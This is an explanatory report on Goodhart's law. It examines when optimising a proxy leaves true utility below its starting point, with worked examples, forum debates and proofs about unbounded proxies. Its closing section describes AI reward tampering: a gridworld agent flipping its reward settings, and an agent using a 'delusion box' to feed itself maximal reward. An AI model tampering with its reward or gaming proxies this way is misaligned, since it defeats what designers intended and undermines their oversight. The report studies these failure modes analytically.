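# Utility functions that avoid Goodhart failure when a proxy is optimised

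## Proxies, true utility and what counts as Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a school that aims at test scores may raise them without improving learning. Researchers in artificial intelligence care about the law because designers can rarely write down exactly what a system should achieve, so they give it a measurable proxy instead. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that the size of the effect depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy, so the problem gets worse as systems become more capable.

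This report is about whether there are goals for which an agent can optimise a proxy as hard as it likes without doing harm, and what such goals would look like. The usual way to make this precise is with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states.

True utility, U, measures how good each state is for the person whose goals are at stake. The proxy, V, is the utility function the agent receives and maximises. The error, e, is V − U.

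For example, the French administration in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts that rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go, so that they could breed and supply more tails. Let V be the number of tails handed in, and let U be the fall in the rat population since the bounty began. To use invented figures, suppose the catchers first kill 100 rats and hand in their tails, so V = U = 100 and e = 0. They then take 500 tails from live rats, which raises V to 600 and e to 500 but leaves U at 100. When the released rats produce 700 young, V stays at 600 but U falls to −600, meaning the city has 600 more rats than before the bounty.

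In the rat example, e looks simpler than it is because one tail and one rat share an obvious unit. Utilities in general have no natural unit or zero point, and multiplying one by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks states, so e is meaningful only once the scales of U and V are fixed. Stuart Armstrong makes this point in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, and therefore treats U and V as fixed functions. A commenter on the post raised the separate concern that often nobody can determine U at all, as with one person's sense of beauty, and so can't compute e either. That is true, and it is much of why the problem is hard in practice, but the definitions require only that U exists.

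### Where the law comes from, and four ways it operates

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart said that any statistical regularity economists find "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The money supply had a fairly stable relationship to economic activity and prices, but according to the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, that relationship broke down when policymakers made the money supply a target.

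The familiar wording about measures and targets is Strathern's, from 1997, and is looser than Goodhart's. The same essay offers the thermostat as a counterexample, since it both measures and targets a room's temperature, yet temperature remains a good measure. The slogan therefore cannot be true of every measure, and there may be more interesting exceptions.

Manheim and Garrabrant group the ways a proxy can diverge from a goal into four mechanisms. The basketball examples come from Scott Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

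- Regressional: picking states for their high V also picks them for high e, so U is predictably lower than V suggests (height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is 6′3″).
- Extremal: states with extreme V may be unlike the ordinary states in which people saw V and U go together (the tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk).
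- Causal: someone raises V by a route that does not raise U (a person who wants to be taller takes up basketball).
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the choice of V (hopeful players lie about their height).

These four kinds describe causes but do not settle how bad the result is. Garrabrant calls the regressional kind by far the most benign, since the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet even though it will disappoint somewhat. In the causal case, an intervention can raise V and leave U unchanged. The extremal and adversarial kinds can have much worse results. Manheim and Garrabrant cover all of these outcomes with one phrase, that further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful". To identify exceptions, we have to treat ineffective and harmful optimisation separately.

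### Failure and shortfall

From here on, Goodhart failure means that true utility ends below its starting value as the agent pushes the proxy towards its highest attainable value. Shortfall means that true utility ends at or above its starting value but below its best attainable value. In the Hanoi example, collecting 500 tails from live rats is a shortfall if nobody breeds rats, but the outcome after breeding is a failure.

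Other writers make a similar distinction. Armstrong distinguishes between the fact that V differs from U and the stronger claim that maximising V is bad for U. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form. These labels do not correspond exactly to failure and shortfall, because "harmful" can mean worse than the best point reached during optimisation, while failure requires ending up worse than at the start.

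Shortfall follows almost by definition. An agent that maximises the proxy V goes to the state where V is highest, and unless the true utility U is also highest there, the agent achieves less U than it could have.

Goodhart failure occurs when optimising the proxy V leaves the true utility U lower than it started. Since U = V − e, this happens exactly when the error e rises by more than V does. Armstrong derives the same condition for an agent that compares a default course of action with the one that maximises V. He also explains why learning that this condition holds is informative. If the agent knows only that V is imperfect, and considers each possible error exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in expectation and its best guess at maximising U is to maximise V. Learning that maximising V would do harm breaks that symmetry and gives the agent a reason to do something else.

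In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a commenter called Isnasene gives a numerical example in which a person's true utility is U = x + 2y, where x and y are amounts of two goods. This person has only ever lived with y = 10 and does not know that y matters, so they adopt the proxy V = x. They also do not know that both goods draw on one pool of resources, which means x + y can never exceed 20.

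| Stage | x | y | V | U | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 | −20 |
| Pool just used up | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| V at its maximum | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The proxy works very well until x = 10. After that, each further unit of x uses up a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so U falls, returning to its starting value at x = 18 and ending at 20. The last column shows that the error ends at exactly zero, so the proxy is perfectly accurate in the state where optimising it has done damage. Whether U ends below its starting value depends on how much the error rises compared with V, not on the size of the error. Here e rose by 20 while V rose by only 18.

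The outcome in this example also depends heavily on the starting point. If y starts at 9 instead of 10, U starts and ends at 20, which counts as a shortfall. If the pool is already used up at the start, with x = y = 10, U falls from the first step. John Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* (2019) argues that this second situation should be common, because where people make easy improvements all the time, they will already have made the ones available. Wentworth adds that even then, optimising a proxy can help for a while if the starting balance was poor.

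Isnasene concluded more generally that the harmful version of the law depends on an agent already having unusually high utility for the universe it is in. Alex Turner, another participant, disagreed, arguing that the main danger is that a powerful agent takes resources from everyone else to pursue its own goal, whether the world starts out good or bad. The two seem to be using different baselines. If things are already about as bad as they can be, U has almost no room to fall, and the powerful agent destroys the better future people might have had. This report calls that loss a shortfall. It could be enormous, and is "milder than failure" only in the sense that nobody ends up below where they began.

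### Safe pairs

A true utility and a proxy form a safe pair if pushing the proxy to its limit never leaves true utility below its starting value. Stated exactly: along every sequence of attainable states on which V approaches its highest attainable value, U does not end below its starting value. (If U keeps oscillating and never settles, take the lowest level it keeps returning to.)

The definition uses sequences of states because V may have no maximum. If V can grow forever, there is always a better state. It covers every sequence because an agent that maximises V has no reason to prefer, among states with equal V, one with high U. If even one sequence that maximises V ruins U, the agent might follow it.

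Safety is a property of the pair of true utility U and proxy V, not of U alone. Every true utility is a safe proxy for itself, and its negative is an unsafe proxy unless the world is already in the worst possible state. So the description "a utility function that avoids Goodhart failure" is incomplete unless it specifies which proxies are being considered. The interesting pairs are those in which V differs from U but is still a plausible stand-in for it.

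Three mathematical terms come up constantly in what people have written about such pairs, and one variable is enough to picture each.

A function is continuous if you can keep the change in its value as small as you like by keeping the change in its input small enough. You can draw its graph over an interval without lifting the pen. The price of posting a letter is not continuous in the letter's weight, because at the top of each weight band an extra fraction of a gram makes the price jump.

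A function is bounded if its values stay between two fixed numbers. For x ≥ 0, the function x/(1 + x) increases from 0 towards 1, passing 1/2 at x = 1 and 9/10 at x = 9, but never reaches 1. It is bounded but has no maximum, so the "highest attainable value" of a proxy with this shape is a limit that the agent can approach but not reach. The function x² has no upper bound.

Compactness is a property of a set, here the set of states an agent can reach. In ordinary n-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is closed (it includes its own edges) and bounded (it does not extend to infinity). On a line, the interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both endpoints, but not if it leaves out 1. The half-line from 0 upwards is not compact either. Compactness matters because a continuous function always has a maximum on a compact set. For example, the function V = x has its maximum at 1 on the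 interval with both endpoints. Without the endpoint 1, V gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it, and on the half-line it grows without limit.

### The claim

Armstrong published the post on 21 October 2019 and remarked in the discussion below it that maximising a proxy does harm only for the kinds of things humans typically care about, not for utility functions in general. Isnasene agreed that exceptions exist but thought they had little to do with humans, because any agent builds a proxy from measurements taken while V was within some range. Pushing V far outside that range may change the environment so much that the measurements no longer apply.

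Isnasene concluded from this that the law fails to apply only if one can keep "making the proxy function arbitrarily large" without changing "the behavior of the observed universe an arbitrary amount". Isnasene added that one can define such utility functions, but that the ones that had come to mind so far had "weird discontinuities". The comment then describes a downward trend in U as V rises, so it concerns harm rather than just shortfall.

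The observed universe, or observed world, is the part of the world's state that people can see or measure. The condition on it has two possible readings. On the strict reading, the observed world does not change at all as V grows, and all the growth comes from parts of the world that nobody can observe. On the looser reading, the observed world may change, but only by a limited amount. For example, a thermometer reading might rise from 20 degrees towards 21 without ever reaching it. The two readings place quite different demands on V, and Isnasene's wording supports the looser one.

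The claim has only modest support. The word "only" makes the condition necessary for avoiding failure, but not sufficient. The remark about discontinuities covers just the examples Isnasene had thought of, and Isnasene wrote down no specific function. Isnasene also retracted the whole comment because of errors in the mathematics and posted a replacement, which is listed in *All of Isnasene's Comments + Replies*. The replacement still allows for exceptions and mentions "maximize entropy" (roughly, make the world as disordered as possible) as a goal with many harmless proxies, but it omits the line about discontinuities. The original claim could still be true despite the faulty argument, and nobody in the thread showed that it was false.

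A single safe pair in which optimising V transforms the observed world would refute the claim, so it makes sense to start with constructed examples. A direct derivation can then settle whether a proxy that grows without limit in a nearly unchanging world must be discontinuous, and decision theory gives independent reasons to distrust discontinuous utility functions. There are also three families of theorems, which cover worlds with limited resources, agents that choose among policies, and random error in the proxy. Finally, there are experiments in which researchers optimised a proxy and tracked what happened to the goal.

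## Examples in which the true utility rises with the proxy

One way to construct a true utility that rises with its proxy is to start with one that falls as the proxy is optimised, and reflect it around the proxy. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong does this with a nail factory. The true utility U is the number of nails produced, and the proxy V is the number of straight pieces of metal. In an ordinary factory nearly every straight piece of metal is a nail, so V looks like a reasonable proxy. But a powerful agent maximising V has no reason to keep making nails. As it takes over more of the world's metal production, V keeps rising and U collapses.

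Now keep the factory, the agent and V as they are, and suppose that the person's true utility is U′ = 2V − U, meaning twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. With invented figures:

| Stage | V | U | e = V − U | U′ = 2V − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Plain rods begin to replace nails | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| The agent controls most of the world's metal | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

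The proxy V is always halfway between the utility U and its mirror utility U′, so U + U′ = 2V. In ordinary production all three are equal, so no one can tell from the factory's records whether its owner wants U or U′. U and U′ can't both fall while V rises, so wherever maximising V ruins U, it benefits U′.

This pair satisfies the strict definition of safety, which covers every way of pushing V to its limit. Each nail is a straight piece of metal, so U can never exceed V, and U′ can never be less than V. If the metal supply is unlimited, V grows forever and so does U′, whatever else the agent does to the world.

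This example refutes Isnasene's claim that a proxy escapes Goodhart's law only if it can grow without limit while the observed world changes by a limited amount. The agent visibly converts as much of the world as it can reach into metal rods, and true utility still rises. There is no discontinuity either, because 2V − U is continuous whenever U and V are.

The mirror utility also shows what went wrong in the argument that Isnasene retracted. Isnasene started from the fact that no policy can produce more U than the policy that maximises U directly. He or she plotted U against V, rescaled V so that one unit of V matched one unit of U somewhere on the curve, and treated the line U = V as a ceiling. Isnasene reasoned that noise in the proxy could only push U below this line, so U would grow more slowly than V and eventually fall.

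The starting fact is correct, but it limits U to the best attainable U, which is unrelated to the value of V. In the table, V rises by 999,000 and U′ rises by 1,999,000. As Armstrong notes, an agent maximising U′ directly would achieve a higher U′, so the result is below the optimum but is not a Goodhart failure.

### What the fear of failure says about true utility

U and U′ fit the factory's records equally well, but everyone assumes the owner wants nails. Armstrong argues that this assumption is knowledge about U. An agent that considers e and −e equally likely should maximise V. In the factory, e leads to U and −e to U′, so anyone who expects maximising V to end badly must think U more likely than U′.

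Armstrong makes this precise by comparing two policies, where a policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. Let π₀ be a default policy and π* the policy that maximises V, and write E(U | π) for the expected value of U under policy π. Maximising the proxy does harm if

E(U | π₀) > E(U | π*).

Substituting V − e for U on both sides gives

E(V | π₀) − E(e | π₀) > E(V | π*) − E(e | π*),

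and moving the terms in e to the left and the terms in V to the right gives

E(e | π*) − E(e | π₀) > E(V | π*) − E(V | π₀) = C.

The number C is how much V the agent gains by maximising it, so it can't be negative. Harm occurs exactly when switching policies raises the expected error by more than C. (The comparison is with the default policy, which matches the definition of Goodhart failure if the default leaves U where it started.)

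An error e and its opposite −e can't both satisfy this inequality, and neither does when switching policies changes the expected error by C or less in either direction. So if opposite errors are equally likely, the probability that an error is harmful is at most 1/2, and usually less.

Suppose C = 100 and the change in error is equally likely to be −150, −50, 50 or 150. The corresponding changes in U are 250, 150, 50 and −50, which average 100, so the agent should maximise V. Only the last case is harmful, so if the agent then learns that maximising V would do harm, it can conclude that the change in error is 150, and it should stay with the default policy. Armstrong adds that C is larger for more powerful agents, so learning that maximising V would do harm rules out more possibilities for them. With C = 200, none of the four changes in error would make maximising V harmful.

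A commenter objected that the inequality restricts U very little when U could be almost anything, since it concerns only the two policies π₀ and π*. Suppose another policy raises V by 99 instead of 100, by completely different means. The agent may learn nothing about the error under this policy from finding out that π* is harmful, so it may still expect a gain of 99. It would then switch to this policy and might do just as much damage. Someone replied that a single bit of information can't be expected to achieve much.

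The commenter who raised the objection suggested assuming instead that the default beats every policy that does too well on V. This might help, or it might just be a complicated way of describing a satisficer, an agent that stops once an outcome is good enough. Isnasene asked where an agent that knows only V would get a probability distribution over errors, since that seems to require knowledge of U that isn't in V. Armstrong concedes in the post that the inequality is not enough to find a good U.

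### Two goods drawing on one pool

The mirror utility is an odd thing to want. Isnasene's example with two goods gives a more ordinary safe pair if we change one number. In the original, U = x + 2y, V = x, and the two goods share a pool of 20. Suppose that the good missing from the proxy is worth half as much as x instead of twice as much, so that U = 2x + y:

| Stage | x | y | V = x | U = x + 2y | U = 2x + y |
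|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| Pool just used up | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| V at its maximum | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

With U = 2x + y, true utility rises throughout, from 14 to 40, the best attainable value. The agent takes the same actions in both cases, including reducing y to zero.

More generally, let U = x + ky, where k is the value of a unit of y compared with a unit of x. True utility starts at 2 + 10k and ends at 20, so the pair is unsafe when k is more than 1.8. If the pool is already used up at the start, with x = y = 10, the threshold drops to 1. Isnasene concluded from such cases that an agent can't tell when to stop from knowing about Goodhart's law. Even if the agent knows that U is a sum of two terms, that V leaves out exactly one of them, and that the constraint is linear, the right policy still depends on how valuable the missing good is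 and how large the pool is.

The choice of proxy matters as much as the true utility, since U = x + 2y fails with one proxy and is safe with another. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth keeps U = x + 2y but uses the proxy V = y, with x + y at most 5. He finds no conflict, because the state with the most y also has the most U. With Isnasene's numbers, an agent maximising y ends at x = 0 and y = 20, and U rises from 22 to 40.

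Removing the limit on resources makes even V = x safe. If x can grow without limit and y can't go below zero, then U = x + 2y is always at least x, so U also grows without limit. Isnasene mentions this case in a later comment and says that an agent with an unlimited pool should never stop optimising. This is a second counterexample to the original claim, and it uses only a weighted sum.

### Starting points and disorder

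According to Isnasene, failure happens to agents whose utility is already unusually high for the universe they are in. The two-good example supports part of this. Maximising V = x leads to x = 20 and y = 0 wherever the agent starts. In that state U = x + 2y equals 20, so maximising V fails exactly when U starts above 20.

But the starting value doesn't have to be unusual. Suppose every combination of x and y that the pool allows is an equally likely starting point. The average value of U = x + 2y is then exactly 20, and half of all starting points lead to failure. If y is worth ten times as much as x, the average rises to about 73, but maximising V still ends at 20, and nine starting points in ten lead to failure. A person who starts with x = 2 and y = 3 has U = 32, less than half the average, and still loses. What matters is whether the start is better than the state to which the proxy leads.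 (There is also a formal version of Isnasene's idea for agents that choose among policies.)

Neth gives an example in which maximising the same proxy raises the true utility from one starting point and lowers it from another. The true utility is U = x + y and the proxy is V = x. Each additional unit of a good uses more resources than the last, so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising V ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, which gives U of about 4.25. This is a slight gain for an agent that starts with 2 of each good (U = 4) and a loss for one that starts with 3 of each (U = 6).

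Wentworth describes the same dependence in a nail factory whose managers choose the shape of the mould. They use the number of nails as a proxy for the nails' total economic value, which also depends on size and strength. *Constructing Goodhart* explains that a random mould is as likely to be too big as too small. A factory producing giant, useless nails can shrink the mould and improve both the number of nails and their size. Once a factory has a sensible mould, making more nails means making them too small.

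Suppose the goal is to maximise entropy, as in Isnasene's example, and V is the amount of fuel burnt. An agent that maximises V will transform the world, and nearly everything it does will increase disorder. If U is the total entropy of an isolated system, every proxy is safe, because under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy doesn't decrease (apart from tiny chance fluctuations), so nobody needs to measure U or design V carefully.

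Most things people value have very low entropy. A living body or a working city is a rare arrangement of matter, and a random disturbance is far more likely to spoil it than improve it. Isnasene later decided that entropy was only a stand-in for the real cause of Goodhart failure, which was having a high utility to lose. This correction seems sensible, since the two-good example doesn't involve disorder.

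### Helping the worst off

Armstrong later looked for pairs more natural than the mirror utility in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. One pair consists of a total or average utilitarian, who judges a state by the sum or average of everyone's welfare, and an agent that tries to do the best it can for the worst-off person. Let U be average welfare and V the welfare of the worst-off person. The average can't be below the minimum, so if V grows without limit, U must as well.

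When V has a ceiling, the starting point matters again. If everyone starts with a welfare of 5, then U = V = 5, and the average is at least 5 in any state where the worst-off person has at least 5. The pair is therefore safe whenever everyone starts with equal welfare, even if the agent reorganises the whole of society.

Average welfare can fall if people start out unequal. Suppose two people have welfare 2 and 10, and the agent can help the poorer one only by taking from the richer one and wasting half of what it takes. It will continue until both have about 4.7, which helps the worst-off person but lowers the average from 6 to about 4.7. One commenter expected average welfare to fall in a similar way once an agent stops limiting its side effects and attends only to the worst off.

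Armstrong generalises the example to any proxy that is a conservative version of the true utility, such as V = log(U), scaled so that the two roughly agree in ordinary circumstances. As V increases, U increases faster and faster. A commenter found this "a bit fishy", correctly noting that an agent maximising log(U) takes the same actions as one maximising U, at least when outcomes are certain. These pairs are safe because both functions rank every state in the same order, and the faster growth of U is only a matter of scale.

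The commenter's own example is better because U and V rank some states differently. Let U = x² + y and V = x. As x rises, the agent loses proportionally less by neglecting y. With Isnasene's pool and starting point, U rises from 14 to 110 to 400. The commenter compares this to a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy, where skill at the expert strategy could be a poor proxy for a novice's results but an excellent one for a strong player's.

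### How common such pairs might be

All of these constructions prove that safe pairs exist, and that they don't need an almost unchanging world. We can't infer from them how often someone who chooses a proxy in good faith will end up with a safe one. Much of the discussion under *The reverse Goodhart problem* is about that question.

One commenter called the mirror utility cheating. On this view, Goodhart's law means that a proxy picked from all those that have tracked a goal in someone's past experience will almost certainly stop tracking it near the optimum. One good proxy doesn't refute this, particularly if the goal was built from the proxy. Another commenter compared the problem to target shooting, where "you don't get the luxury of drawing your bullseye after you shoot".

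Armstrong replied that the construction is symmetric. U′ is 2V − U and U is 2V − U′, so given V the two are equally well defined. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if V is GDP and U is human flourishing, then U′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which is surely more complicated than human flourishing. Armstrong answered that U′ is almost as easy to define, since GDP is easy to define by assumption.

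Armstrong is right that complexity alone doesn't explain why we expect failure, but the reply doesn't account for people having goals before they choose proxies. Nobody starts out wanting as much GDP and as little flourishing as possible. The earlier calculation that at most half of errors are harmful has the same weakness. It depends on opposite errors being equally likely, and nobody in either discussion gave a reason to believe that about human goals.

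Another commenter suggested a default rule. Two quantities should be uncorrelated unless there is a good reason for a correlation, and having moved together in ordinary circumstances is not a good enough reason to expect them to do so in extreme ones. A powerful optimiser takes the world to extremes, so the correlation breaks and true utility falls back towards its average. The commenter then went through some cases:

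- GDP and human flourishing fit the default, so we should expect failure.
- GDP and twice GDP minus flourishing don't fit it, because GDP appears in both.
- The mass of an object and its number of protons and neutrons are linked by physics, so an optimiser can push one very far before the other stops following. (It would eventually make a black hole.)
- The welfare of the worst-off person and average welfare have a mathematical link, so the default is at least open to question, and the answer depends on the details.

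This rule explains why the safe pairs above tend to look contrived. In each of them, an equation, a law of physics, or the relative value of the goods links U to V. Someone who has seen U and V rise together has no reason to trust the proxy unless they know about such a link.

One participant also argued empirically that Goodhart had seen many measures diverge from their goals for the worse and none for the better. The participant said that later analysis had found only two kinds of exception: either the proxy was very close to the goal, or people had little to gain by manipulating it, as with age limits for senior discounts. But this is a generalisation from memory, not a survey, and people are more likely to discuss measures that went wrong.

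### When committing to a guess is the best policy

Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), published two years before the post on reverse Goodhart, considers an agent that is uncertain about the true utility. In its example, a robot moves along a row of three squares, one step at a time. The true utility is either U_L, which gives 1 point for each turn spent on the left square, or U_R, which gives 1 point for each turn spent on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to U_L and 49.9% to U_R, and it can't get any more information.

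The robot's proxy V is the probability-weighted sum of the two candidate utilities, so the robot goes left and stays there forever. Before the probabilities are known, even someone who cares only about U_R should endorse the policy of pursuing the likelier candidate. This is true although the outcome looks like a typical case of Goodhart's law, in which a tiny difference in probability has made U_R irrelevant. If U_R is as likely to be the more probable candidate as the less probable one, the policy earns an expected half a point of U_R per turn. A robot that walks back and forth without stopping is on the right square only one turn in four, so it earns a quarter of a point per turn.

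If U_R is correct, the robot earns nothing, but it would also have earned nothing by standing still, so this report calls the result a shortfall rather than a failure. Armstrong then asks why we still expect much worse from real proxies, and lists the features that would justify that expectation.

In the simplest case, the agent maximises the single most likely candidate instead of the weighted sum. In the three-square world, both methods lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour if we add a compromise square that gives 0.7 per turn under U_L and 0.5 under U_R. The weighted sum there is about 0.60, compared with 0.501 on the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise. A robot that considered only U_L would not.

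A more serious problem is that the true utility may have a low probability or not be among the candidates. Learning methods tend to prefer simple explanations, and what people want is probably complicated, so a crude proxy can easily seem more likely than the true utility. Armstrong thinks solving this is probably the most important task in the area.

The true utility may also be hard to increase. Giving people flourishing lives is difficult, but increasing a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" may be easy. An agent that considers many candidate utility functions will focus on those it can increase a lot with little effort, provided they are not too improbable. Armstrong's remedy is to rescale the candidates so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger, but every known way of rescaling introduces small distortions.

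In another example, returns diminish, so that after n turns on a square, another turn there is worth only 1/(log n + 1). This value falls slowly, to about 0.18 after 100 turns and 0.10 after 10,000, but the decline is enough to change the robot's best policy. As long as both candidates have some probability, the robot does best by returning to both squares forever. Even if it is 90% sure of U_L, after roughly 3,000 turns on the left another turn there is worth no more than an early turn on the right (ignoring the cost of the walk).

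Armstrong thinks that much of our fear of Goodhart's law arises because people's values have diminishing returns, but the proxies they write down are often linear. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both, although a simple sum might give them equal scores.

The last consideration is how the candidates interact. The compromise square is a gain from trade, so mistakes about the true utility do less harm. If it is replaced with a square worth 1.5 to U_L and −0.1 to U_R, the weighted sum is about 0.70 and the robot goes there. If U_R is true, the outcome is then worse than if the robot had done nothing. This is the only version of the robot example that produces Goodhart failure, and it does so because the best state for one candidate is actively bad for the other.

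Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if the agent uses a weighted mix of candidate utilities, the true utility is among them without an unfair penalty, the candidates are on comparable scales, and the mix includes any diminishing returns. These conditions are demanding, and Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the argument also assumes the agent can't learn more about the true utility. If it can, committing to the current best guess is almost always worse. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that spreading probability over possible utilities doesn't fully solve even regressional Goodhart, though its author had earlier claimed that it did.

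Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) gives a more specific account of which mistakes matter. It divides variables into those that are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount, those that are necessary for anything else to have value (such as the existence of conscious minds), and those that are disastrous if they go negative (such as suffering). An agent can get the weights somewhat wrong without much harm, but if it treats a necessary variable as merely valuable, it may trade that variable away for more of something else.

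Leaving out a variable is dangerous for the same reason, and according to the post, the Goodhart problem will always remain if key variables are missing. An agent whose goal mentions only GDP and human survival has no reason to care about happiness, whatever function of the two it maximises. But a variable can matter without being key in this sense. If U = 2x + y, maximising the proxy V = x still leads to the best attainable state, because each unit of y the agent gives up yields a unit of x, which is worth twice as much.

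## Proxies that grow without limit while the observed world barely changes

Isnasene's kind of proxy grows without limit while the world barely changes. The theorem about continuous functions on compact sets is enough to work out what such a proxy must look like.

Each state of the world has an observed part, o, and a hidden part, h. In general, V may depend on both.

On the strict reading, o stays exactly the same while V grows. V must therefore depend on h, because if it depended only on o, it would stay the same too. For example, V could be the number stored in a sealed computer that nobody can inspect. This proxy has no discontinuities, but people use proxies because they can measure them, and nobody can measure this one. A state with V = 10 looks exactly like a state with V = 10 million, so no past observations could have given anyone a reason to think that V correlates with U. If the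 computer displayed the number on a screen, the number would be part of o, so o would change whenever V did.

### When limited change is allowed

On the looser reading, o may change, but only by a limited amount. Suppose o consists of n measurements, the proxy V depends only on o, and the attainable values of o form a compact region. If V is continuous, it has a maximum on that region, so a V that grows without limit must be discontinuous somewhere in it.

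The proof also shows that if V has no upper limit, it takes arbitrarily large values near a point of discontinuity. For every whole number k, the region contains a state where V is greater than k. Because the region is compact, some sequence of these states, with k increasing, converges to a state o* in the region. V therefore takes arbitrarily large values however close to o* we look. If V were continuous at o*, its values along the sequence would instead approach the finite number V(o*), so V is discontinuous there.

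V must have no upper limit around some state, which fits Isnasene's phrase "weird discontinuities" rather well. Decision theorists have separate reasons to distrust such functions. An ordinary jump, like those in the price of posting a letter, isn't enough, because there is still a highest price for letters up to any given weight.

The argument has two exceptions. One is a region with a missing edge point. Suppose a thermometer reading T can rise from 20 degrees towards 21 but never reach it, and let V = 1/(21 − T). Then V is 1 at 20 degrees, 10 at 20.9 and 1,000 at 20.999, and it is continuous at every attainable temperature because it is undefined only at 21. But V has to keep getting steeper to grow without limit. If it could change by at most 5 per degree, it could rise by at most 5 over this one-degree range.

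The other exception is a world that takes infinitely many numbers to describe. One example is an endless row of dials, all set to 0, with the size of a change measured by the usual distance formula. Dial k adds nothing to V until it passes halfway, then adds steadily more, up to k when the dial reaches 1. Turning dial 1,000,000 all the way up changes the world by as much as turning up dial 1, but it raises V to 1,000,000 instead of 1. V is still continuous, because the states in which it is large don't get arbitrarily close to any single state. Any two states that each have a different single dial fully turned up are about 1.41 apart.

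Real instruments are finite in number and have limited precision, so they can produce only finitely many combinations of readings. A proxy computed from those readings therefore has a highest value, whether or not it is continuous.

The same theorem covers proxies that depend on both parts of the world. If o and h both stay in compact regions, a continuous V has a maximum. So, apart from the two exceptions, if a continuous proxy grows without limit while the observed world barely changes, something hidden must also grow without limit.

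### An example with one variable

Let the observed world be a single number x between 0 and 4. Let V(x) = 1/|x − 2|, except that V(2) = 0. If the agent starts at x = 2.1, V starts at 10. The last two columns of the table give two possible true utilities.

| x | Distance moved | V | U = x | U = 4 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0 | 10 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2.001 | 0.099 | 1,000 | 2.001 | 1.999 |
| 2.000001 | 0.099999 | 1,000,000 | 2.000001 | 1.999999 |
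| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent can multiply V by 100,000 while changing each true utility by less than 0.1. Raising V from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes a move of less than 0.001. However, the agent must never reach 2, because V drops to zero there.

V becomes arbitrarily large only as x approaches 2, so any continuous U approaches U(2), and the pair is safe exactly when U(2) is at least the starting value of U. It is therefore safe for U = 4 − x, but U = x technically gives a Goodhart failure, although a tiny one. The size of V can't be used to tell which case applies, because V only measures how close x is to 2, and there is no reason why x = 2 should be a good outcome.

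The loss in U is limited here because the agent moves only a short distance. If U changes by at most L per unit of x, an agent that changes x by at most 0.1 can't reduce U by more than 0.1 × L.

### Reward counters

The most realistic candidate for a proxy that rises while the world stays the same is a number inside the agent. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward as it acts, and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind. Here, the observed reward is V and the intended reward is U. A physical machine computes the observed reward, so a capable agent might raise V by interfering with the machine instead of doing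 the task. Researchers often call this wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains through electrodes and neglected to eat.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds but not rocks, so U is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. The reward program computes V by multiplying each count by a setting of +1 or −1 and adding the results, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on a particular tile. The agent maximises V by setting both to +1 and then pushing everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks, V ends at 3 and U ends at −1, below its starting value of 0. This is Goodhart failure, but the agent has also rearranged the visible world, because the reward program still counts only objects in the goal area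 after the settings change.

An agent that can write its reward directly doesn't need to change anything else to raise it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so an agent with the box can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since the reward can't exceed 1 if there is no box. So the agent will use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r = 0.5.

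Ring and Orseau argue that agents rewarded for reaching a goal or for predicting their inputs would also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on it, because the agent can't learn about the rest of the world from inputs it has made up.

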